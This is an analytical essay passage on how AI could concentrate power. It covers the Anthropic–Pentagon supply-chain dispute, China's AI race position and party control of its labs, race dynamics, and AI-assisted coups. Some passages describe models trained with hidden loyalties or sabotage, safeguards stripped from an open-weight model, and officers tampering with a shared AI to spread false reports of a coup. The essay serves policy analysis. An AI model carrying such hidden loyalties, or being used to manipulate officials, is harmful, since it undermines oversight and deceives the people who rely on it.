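The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence work, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

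In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do to Americans' privacy, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should decide how Claude could be used.

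On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, labelling it a supply-chain risk and stopping it from working with the government. Alternatively, it might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

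Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day. In early March, Hegseth issued formal designations under two laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

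| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early decision | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: against Anthropic, 2–1 |

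In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair chance to respond. The military procurement law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but later dropped that argument because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

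Lin found other signs that the official reason was a pretext. The only explanation in the official record was a four-page memo that an official, Emil Michael, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a contract. But Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She rejected the company's argument that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to give it.

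The appeals court in Washington was more willing to trust the Pentagon's judgement. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. Katsas found no breach of the 2018 law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

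The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's attempt to cut it off from every military contractor. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its own systems and bar the use of Claude in defence work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

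### What the two sides take the dispute to show

The administration sees the dispute as one about civilian control of the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and argued that the president and the American people, not unelected technology executives, should direct the armed forces. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, Thayer (2026) made a narrower case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that Anthropic could criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had underestimated the uncertainty an army faces if the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

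By the time of Lin's ruling, the Pentagon said it was worried that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude. People who fear secret loyalties in AI have a reason to take this argument seriously, though Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the appeals ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The CCIA, a technology trade association, also criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

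Part of the judges' reasoning could apply to any AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", descriptions that fit every frontier model. The government would still need a reason to distrust the particular supplier, but in Anthropic's case much of that reason came from a disagreement over contract terms.

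Anthropic refused the executive branch and survived. It kept its two limits, spoke publicly and won one of its two cases. But more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and it estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company facing this kind of pressure might have given in.

Anthropic's refusal also did little to keep AI from the Pentagon. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break. Anthropic's competitors did not join the refusal, though employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

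The limits Anthropic was defending were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. It couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only if somebody told it. If AI replaced the officials who might report violations, a contract would protect the public even less.

The executive also turned out to need Anthropic. After the company announced its Mythos model in April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports at the time said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The government was seeking Anthropic's help while arguing in court that the company was too risky to use. This suggests that a company far ahead of its rivals would have more bargaining power than Anthropic had in February, but a president would also have a stronger reason to take control of such a company.

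### Courts, states and elections

The courts restrained the executive in this dispute. Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Trump's order, and the government complied with her injunction for the next five months without seeking an emergency stay. This compliance is evidence that the present administration does not simply ignore judges. But Lin's final ruling came five months after the injunction, and the appeals court ruled more than six months after Anthropic filed its case.

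Whether courts can act fast enough depends on what the executive is doing. A court can restore a cancelled contract, but it can't do much about surveillance data that an agency has already used against somebody or an election that has already taken place. It can order an automated agency to stop, but somebody has to change the instructions given to the agency's AI systems. At present, a judge can threaten individual officials with contempt if they disobey. If a few people close to the president controlled all the systems, fewer officials would have to choose between obeying him and obeying the court.

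Federalism also makes a self-coup harder. State and local governments run elections, including presidential ones, and employ most of the country's police. Even a president who controlled every federal agency would face governors with their own legal powers and officers. Schneier and Sanders note that states influence Americans' daily lives much more than the federal government does. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area over the Illinois state government's objections while a lawsuit continued.

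AI might weaken part of the check that states place on the president. The federal government often relies on state and local officers because it has too few of its own, and it cannot order them to enforce federal law. An agency with enough automated investigators would need less of their help, though it would still need people, or eventually robots, to make arrests.

The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, which showed that voters could still defeat the president's party while his administration was trying to expand its use of AI. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, an opposition majority in either chamber will be able to investigate the executive and refuse to fund its plans. Passing a law that restrains the president's AI will be much harder, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

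### How slowly the government adopts AI

Rozenshtein's mechanisms can have little effect until the government uses AI widely, and it has been slow to do so. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) reported that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Pentagon accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, and civilian agencies were further behind. They had old computer systems, few technical staff and complicated purchasing rules, and their employees had little to gain from taking a risk on something new.

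Federal use of AI has grown quickly from that low base. Rozenshtein said in his lecture that the number of generative AI uses in the federal government had risen ninefold in a year, and that the Pentagon had awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. But in May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the best AI had not fundamentally changed how the executive branch works, and they expected the government to remain behind private companies for some time.

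The ban on Claude also indicates how widely the executive branch had adopted AI by early 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed 13 civilian departments and agencies that took steps to stop using Anthropic's products, most of them within about a week. AI use had evidently spread well beyond the Pentagon, but agencies that could drop one of their main AI models so quickly had not replaced their staff with it. The Pentagon, which had integrated Claude more deeply, allowed up to 180 days to phase it out.

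The same episode shows that a president does not always need to replace officials to be obeyed. Agencies began following Trump's order within hours, although Lin later found that many of their actions were illegal. But an order to stop using a chatbot is routine, and few civil servants would risk their careers to resist it. They might behave differently if a president told them to falsify election records, so their obedience in February is weak evidence of how they would act in a self-coup.

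The government's slow adoption of AI makes an AI-enabled self-coup less likely in the next year or two, but it may offer less protection later. Forethought warns that a government that delays using AI may rush to adopt it after a crisis, with less time for testing and only a few powerful suppliers to choose from. Somebody could then demand loyal systems and meet little informed opposition. Uneven adoption could also shift power within the government. If the White House learned to use AI effectively before Congress and the courts did, it might take over work they could no longer keep up with.

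Goldsmith was very sceptical that the government would have the competence to build Rozenshtein's system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that it probably could not do so across the whole government, but he thought narrower uses were realistic. For example, a model could score every asylum application, and a president could adjust it to approve or reject more people. That would meaningfully increase presidential power but fall far short of giving a president control of the country.

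### This president or any president

Arguments about the executive often combine claims about Donald Trump's administration with claims about the presidency. These two kinds of claims need different evidence, and only those about the presidency will still apply after he leaves office.

| Question | Present administration | Any president |
|---|---|---|
| Would he use AI to escape a check? | Lin found that the government illegally punished a critic | Earlier presidents also sought more control of the bureaucracy |
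| Can he get the AI? | The Pentagon demanded all lawful uses and turned to other suppliers | Most frontier companies are under American jurisdiction |
| Would officials stop him? | Agencies quickly obeyed the ban on Claude | AI could replace many of the officials who might refuse |
| Would courts stop him? | The government complied with Lin's injunction | Courts often defer on national security |

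The evidence about the present administration is mixed and mostly concerns motive. Punishing a company for public criticism shows a willingness to use state power against an opponent. Wanting unrestricted use of a product the government pays for is more ordinary, and neither amounts to a plan to cancel an election. The administration also kept defending its case in court and obeyed a ruling it disliked.

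The claims about the office mainly concern means and opportunity. Goldsmith pointed out that Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt also tried to impose their will on the bureaucracy. The Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development across the government. Rozenshtein expects both parties to want presidential power when they hold the office. If the appeals ruling stands, future defence secretaries of either party will be able to rely on it when a company refuses their terms.

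A cautious president could therefore increase the risk without wanting to seize power. He might automate the civil service to save money, use it lawfully for four years and leave office on time. The next president would inherit a government with far fewer people who could refuse his orders, and could change whose instructions its AI systems followed without dismissing anyone.

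## China's party-state

China's leaders already govern without competitive elections or independent courts, so they don't need AI to take over their own country. People who rank them as the most likely to use AI to concentrate power fear that they would use it to dominate other countries. The argument is that China is second to the United States in AI and more likely than any other country to overtake it, and that the Communist Party can direct the companies that build Chinese AI. If those companies gained a decisive lead, on this view, the party would use it abroad.

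Few people outside China dispute that the state is autocratic. The evidence for the other steps in the argument is mixed, and there is least evidence about what the party would do with a decisive lead in AI.

### Why some people fear China most

Amodei thinks the Chinese Communist Party has "hands down the clearest path" to a totalitarian state run with AI. The party already operates a high-tech surveillance system and has used AI in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's north-west. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in autocracies that buy Chinese surveillance technology. He says he has no animus towards China and expects the Chinese people to suffer most.

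He describes four tools that an autocracy could combine: swarms of armed drones, surveillance that can read everyone's messages, propaganda tailored to each person, and an AI strategist he calls a "virtual Bismarck". A government could use all four against its own people, and against foreigners too if no other country had AI as good.

Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would prevent this, because AI might find a rival's nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country could also fall to surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment to retaliate. Other countries could build defences, but only with comparably powerful AI, and the leader might pull further ahead as each generation of AI helped build the next.

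Most of this reasoning applies to any country with a decisive lead. The party's record of repression is strong evidence that AI would entrench it at home, but weaker evidence that it would try to rule other countries.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses him as a main example of the "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. He thought that a lead of a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, and that the resulting weapons could defeat even a nuclear power. He expected China to be a "formidable adversary" once its government mobilised. He wanted the United States to get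 clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of its benefits and a promise of non-interference.

Aschenbrenner was right that Chinese developers would remain serious competitors, but it is less clear that their government has joined the race he described. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a tool and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

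### How close China is to overtaking

By some measures, China's AI models are nearly as good as those of the United States. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that within a day Kimi K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for one kind of web programming, the first Chinese model to do so.

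A small difference in test scores can still take months to close, and Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months. An earlier congressional report on the Chinese company DeepSeek put the American lead at about three months, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.

In a joint report on Chinese AI published on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in areas such as cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their main evidence was a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In September, an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

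A five-month gap isn't much shorter than a six-month one. The gap matters to a bank that needs time to patch its systems, but it also means that an American company had the capability first.

The chairmen also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from copying. They accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and then training their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation. If the chairmen are right, China is less likely to overtake the United States, because copying can keep a developer close to the leader but won't by itself put it ahead.

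CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies rejected the charge that Kimi came from stolen material, in a joint letter opposing a ban on open-weight models. Several of these companies are not neutral, because they profit when people run such models. But if they are right, Chinese developers are more capable in their own right than the charge implies, which makes it more plausible that China could overtake the United States.

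China might have a better chance of gaining an AI advantage in manufacturing than in research. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that Chinese manufacturers produce valuable data as they put AI to work, and that open-weight models let them do this without the best chips. American limits on chips for training might therefore not stop China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI. China already makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, and manufacturing capacity would matter to a country that wanted to conquer others because it would need drones and robots as well as software.

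China could also close the gap suddenly by stealing the weights of the best American model, although it would have fewer chips to run the model on. Without a theft or a long American slowdown, an American company will probably reach the next dangerous capability first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

### How the party controls AI companies

Chinese executives have much less room to defy their government than American ones. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public. The share sale would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier.

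The law gives the party further control. A 2017 law requires companies to help the intelligence services, and rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". HSToday reported that the congressional report on DeepSeek found the company's chatbot altered answers to fit party propaganda. Anthropic sued the US government in 2026 and won one of its two cases, which a Chinese AI company could hardly expect to do against its own government. Because the party has this much control, people rarely name the heads of Chinese companies among those who might seize power.

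China's government says openly in its published policies that it wants control at home. The national AI plan of 2017 called AI irreplaceable for maintaining social stability, partly because AI could track changes in how groups of people think. The plan also set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The documents are milder on foreign policy. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", a phrase that the US House Homeland Security Committee treats as evidence of a strategy to make other countries dependent.

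The milder documents are weak evidence that the party has no plan to dominate the world, since a government with such a plan would be unlikely to publish it. They do fit Chan's view that the party mainly wants AI to strengthen the economy and the state.

The party's treatment of open-weight models shows how its control works in practice. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* examines why a party that values control would let companies give away their best models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing allowed a model as capable as Kimi K3 to be released openly. President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a speech the day after Moonshot announced K3, though he also warned about how fast AI was advancing.

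CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreigners' access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as banning public release. Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and the government cannot now recall them.

The party can probably stop a company from releasing a model when it wants to, but it leaves many decisions to the companies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that state support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but was not the only cause. The companies also had commercial reasons to publish them. Stopping a release is much easier than ordering a company to invent something. The party's authority would help it take over a decisive AI system that a Chinese company had built, but may do little to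 help the company build one before its American rivals.

### American companies that use Chinese models

The House chairmen's report is mainly about a different kind of power, which China might gain by making foreign companies depend on its AI. The two committees investigated for seven months and used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, as examples. They found that both startups and large companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

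Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives more detail from the report. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built its main Cursor model on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

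The chairmen compare this to the telecoms equipment that American networks bought from Huawei and ZTE. The equipment was cheap and it worked, but Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

Whether the use of these models gives Beijing power over American companies depends on how they run them.

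| What Beijing might do | If the company runs a downloaded copy | If a Chinese company hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | No | Yes |
| Read the company's data | No, unless the software around the model sends it | Yes |
| Change the model's behaviour | Only before the download | At any time |
| Withhold newer versions | Yes | Yes |

Airbnb runs its copies of the Chinese models on servers in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to a different model almost immediately. If Beijing banned new releases, these companies would have ageing models and some expensive work replacing them, but they would not have to obey an order from Beijing in the meantime.

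The comparison with Huawei is therefore only partly right. A downloaded model can be harder to trace than a radio mast, because people copy, modify and rename it. But a company can keep using the model without its developer's help, whereas a phone network depends on its supplier for spare parts and updates.

The most serious possibility is a hidden loyalty or flaw that the developer trained into the model before release. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen cite research finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This could be deliberate sabotage or a side effect of training the models to avoid those topics. Either way, users can inherit a problem without knowing about it. The example falls far short of showing that Beijing can control the models, but the chairmen are right that ordinary tests might miss a better-hidden flaw.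 Their proposals to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and critical infrastructure would limit the damage from such a flaw.

The report also warns that anyone can remove the safeguards from a Chinese model. According to the report, doing this to Zhipu's model cost about $4,400 and cut the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This helps criminals everywhere but gives Beijing no particular power over them.

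Dependence could grow if Chinese companies sell more of the services around their free models. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that this is the plan, and that China is repeating Huawei's strategy by giving away the weights and selling everything else. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But American cloud companies may take some of this business by hosting the models themselves. Microsoft was reportedly considering offering DeepSeek's model from its own American data centres, according to FDD (2026), a think tank that favours a hard line on China.

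Beijing also has to choose between giving the party exclusive access to its best models and making more foreigners depend on Chinese AI. Foreign companies will look elsewhere if it keeps the models at home, but if it keeps publishing them, foreigners will have the same models as the party.

### Whether repression at home implies domination abroad

The strongest objection to Amodei's argument is that an autocratic government isn't necessarily an aggressive one. Many autocracies have shown little interest in ruling foreigners, and democracies have built empires. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several. A party that spies on its citizens to stay in power may mainly want foreign countries to leave it alone.

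China has ambitions beyond the territory it governs. It claims Taiwan, refuses to rule out taking it by force, and has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. This is good evidence that the party might use superior AI against its neighbours, but much weaker evidence that it would try to rule Europe or the United States.

People who fear China most can reply that its present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain that foreign governments might not trust even a sincere American promise of restraint, because a country's intentions can change as its leaders change or as domination becomes easier. The same applies to China, where voters, judges and journalists would restrain leaders less than in the United States.

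Fear could also lead a country to dominate others without wanting to rule them. A government with a decisive lead might shut down every rival AI project just to keep anyone from overtaking it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American power. If officials in Beijing think that way, they may regard any American lead as a threat to the party's survival.

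These replies make both Chinese and American domination more plausible. But fewer people could stop China's leaders than America's from acting on such a fear.

The earlier illustrative comparison gave China's leadership 0.5% and an American president 0.9%, but that order depends heavily on the estimates for China. If China's chance of decisive access to AI doubled from 10% to 20%, its leadership would rank first, at 1%. But if its leadership were 25% likely to try, instead of 50%, it would need a 36% chance of access to match the president.

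### Why the first opportunity may be American

Tom Davidson of Forethought told 80,000 Hours that he focuses on the United States because it leads in AI, so the danger could appear there first. He also thought it might be the best starting point for anyone who wanted to take over the world, because it is already very powerful.

He gave a historical comparison, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. The British Empire grew from about 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900, helped by its lead in the Industrial Revolution. Its output grew by a factor of about 8.6 relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative gain would take the United States from 25% of world output to about 74%.

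That calculation depends much more on who leads in AI than on who is richer now. China produces about 17% of world output, and the same gain would take it to about 64%. Neither figure is a forecast, because the British gains took four centuries and involved a lot of conquest.

The first country able to use AI to concentrate power may not do so. An American president who wanted to would have to get past Congress, the courts, the states and the companies that own the AI. If those checks held, the United States might not use its opportunity, and China could get one later. The United States could also lose its lead through theft, or by slowing down for safety while China carried on.

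Someone who ranks China first on likelihood therefore has to believe that the United States will lose its advantage or decline to use it, and that China will then gain an advantage large enough to matter. If American and Chinese AI stay a few months apart and neither country suddenly accelerates, neither may ever be able to dominate the other. Amodei points out that even then, several powers might hold each other in check while each repressed its own population.

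### The "Manhattan Trap"

Fear of China may make it easier for someone to concentrate power in Washington. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence before anyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons given for such a race are also reasons against it.

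They start from two assumptions that supporters of a race make. Superintelligent AI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and want above all to survive. From these, they derive three dangers:

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack American data centres before the AI was ready. The United States could try to work in secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide.
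- **Loss of control.** AI able to defeat the world's armies would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. A race would shorten that time further.
- **Power concentration.** Whoever controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over foreigners. It might be one company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. A race would also require speed and secrecy, which would keep the public out of the decisions.

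The most important danger here is that a small group could win the AI race in the name of democracy and then be in a position to carry out a coup, leaving voters dependent on its goodwill.

Katzke and Futerman show how a danger to democracy at home could change a government's decision about whether to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which American leaders consider equally bad, so they build it. But if a system that stayed under American control had a 20% chance of ending American democracy, and this was just as bad, the total risk from building would be 28%, and holding back would be safer.

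The two countries would still have to trust each other. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but wants to race if the other races. Their example gives each state these payoffs:

| This state's choice | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state does better on average by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could provide that much confidence. But this threshold assumes that winning alone is worth only 2. If a government valued it at 9, it would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, it would race whatever its rival did.

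American supporters of a race tend to value winning highly because they expect a democratic victor to behave well. Katzke and Futerman answer that a country might not stay democratic after building such a system. A weakness of their model is that it treats a state as a single actor that wants to survive, while power concentration harms some people in the state and benefits others. A president who expected to control the AI might not see the loss of checks on the presidency as a harm at all, and so might have little reason to avoid a race, despite being among the people best placed to do so.

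Amodei would rather limit how democracies use AI than give up their lead. He wants a complete ban on using it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. Such limits would reduce the danger if they held. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over two such limits suggests that a government may resist them, especially when it believes it is in a race.

Policies aimed at China differ in how much power they concentrate. A secret national project would put far more power in a few hands than refusing to sell chips to China, which doesn't require merging American companies or hiding their work from Congress. Katzke and Futerman likewise distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep developing AI while making it harder to threaten other countries' survival with it, for example by writing respect for their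 sovereignty into the published rules for its AI. They doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. If it isn't, the arguments for racing and for fearing a Chinese victory are both weaker.

### Who in the party would gain

AI could also shift power within the party, though people often describe "China" or "the party" as a single actor. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the party doesn't have absolute control of China today. Many soldiers would refuse a truly terrible order, and the party has to keep the people who run the economy reasonably content. If obedient AI replaced both groups, one person could hold all the power.

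The wider elite would then have much to lose. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that generals and the thousand or so most senior party members might oppose systems that let a handful of people rule without them. Davidson agreed, and said this was why he favoured openness about whom an AI system obeys. That openness would be hard to achieve in China, where a general who asked whether the army's new drones obeyed the party or only Xi might seem disloyal. Xi has already purged many senior officers.

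Under Chinese military doctrine, the army belongs to the party rather than the state, so nobody would be surprised by drones that put the party's orders above the law. That makes it especially hard to notice whether the drones serve the party as a whole or only its leader. Requiring approval from most of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party, would let its members keep a check on the general secretary. They would lose that check if the drones accepted orders from the general secretary alone.

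In October 1976, less than a month after Mao Zedong died, his successor Hua Guofeng had four powerful rivals arrested, including Mao's widow. He could do so because the commander of the leaders' bodyguards joined the plot. Guards that obeyed one person and could not change sides would have protected whoever controlled them.

Senior officials may still support AI surveillance because it protects them from a popular revolt. But a system that can read citizens' messages can also read theirs, and after helping to build it for use against the public, they could find that the leader no longer needs them either. That would affect other countries too, because a leader with an automated army could start a war without having to persuade any generals that it was worth fighting.

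## Militaries and security services acting on their own

A general who can refuse to fight for a leader may also be able to remove him. AI could help officers or intelligence chiefs take power for themselves, but it could also let the leader they serve rule without their support.

### How coups succeed

In *Seizing power*, Singh describes coups as coordination games, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana told him that they chose the side they expected to win, partly to protect their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). Other scholars had instead treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

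Singh models this choice with a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather agree than clash. Suppose two army units must each back either the government or the plotters. Each cell in this illustrative table lists the first unit's payoff, then the second unit's.

| | Second unit backs the government | Second unit backs the plotters |
|---|---|---|
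| First unit backs the government | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First unit backs the plotters | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The first unit prefers the government, but it does better by backing the plotters if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that the second unit will back them. If a clash were much worse, with a payoff of −10 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to about 52%, so officers' own preferences matter less when they have a greater fear of civil war.

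Generals are better placed than captains to shape what other officers expect, which helps explain why generals' coups succeed more often. These expectations can also make a strong plot fail. In August 1991, the Soviet Union's top officers supported a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, but Boris Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters had little support. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would disobey.

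Capozza's *When Coups Win* also treats coups as a coordination problem, and finds that adding people to a plot does not by itself help it succeed. The plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rates.

Singh's theory has limits. Seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana, and Orbach offers two cases in which beliefs mattered more. In July 1944, both the German officers who tried to kill Hitler and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while he was alive, and the plot collapsed once it was clear he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to lean towards a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, which failed after loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

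Expectations therefore seem to determine whether a coup succeeds mainly where officers could plausibly either support or oppose it. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a plotter in the United States could not even start a conversation about a coup, because officers are so committed to the rule of law.

### What changes when officers command machines

A colonel planning a coup today has to wonder whether his troops will obey him or back whichever side they expect to win. If he had enough autonomous weapons that followed his orders, he would not have this problem, and other units would have a good reason to stay in their barracks.

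How much AI helps an officer seize power depends on how many machines he commands. Filan suggested to Davidson on AXRP that an admiral might make his robots loyal to himself, but that several admirals would have to do the same for a coup to work. A country may have dozens of senior commanders, but if they can succeed only together, the total risk is not the sum of each one's chance of trying, as it might be with rival company heads.

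Davidson thought the people who buy military AI and set up its software might be better placed to act than those who give orders in battle. If he is right, technical officers with little public profile could pose a greater risk than prominent generals.

AI could also change what officers believe about each other. Forethought describes an army that still has human soldiers, most of whom get strategic advice from the same AI because it is better than its competitors. During a foreign crisis, some senior officers become convinced that the civilian government will fatally compromise national security. A few who are cleared to use the most advanced cyber tools tamper with the AI so that it tells everyone the army already supports a coup. In the game above, this pushes every unit past its threshold at the same moment.

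An officer who hears a rumour today can call a colleague to check it. If both officers have consulted the same AI, the colleague's answer will sound like independent confirmation even though it repeats the same false report.

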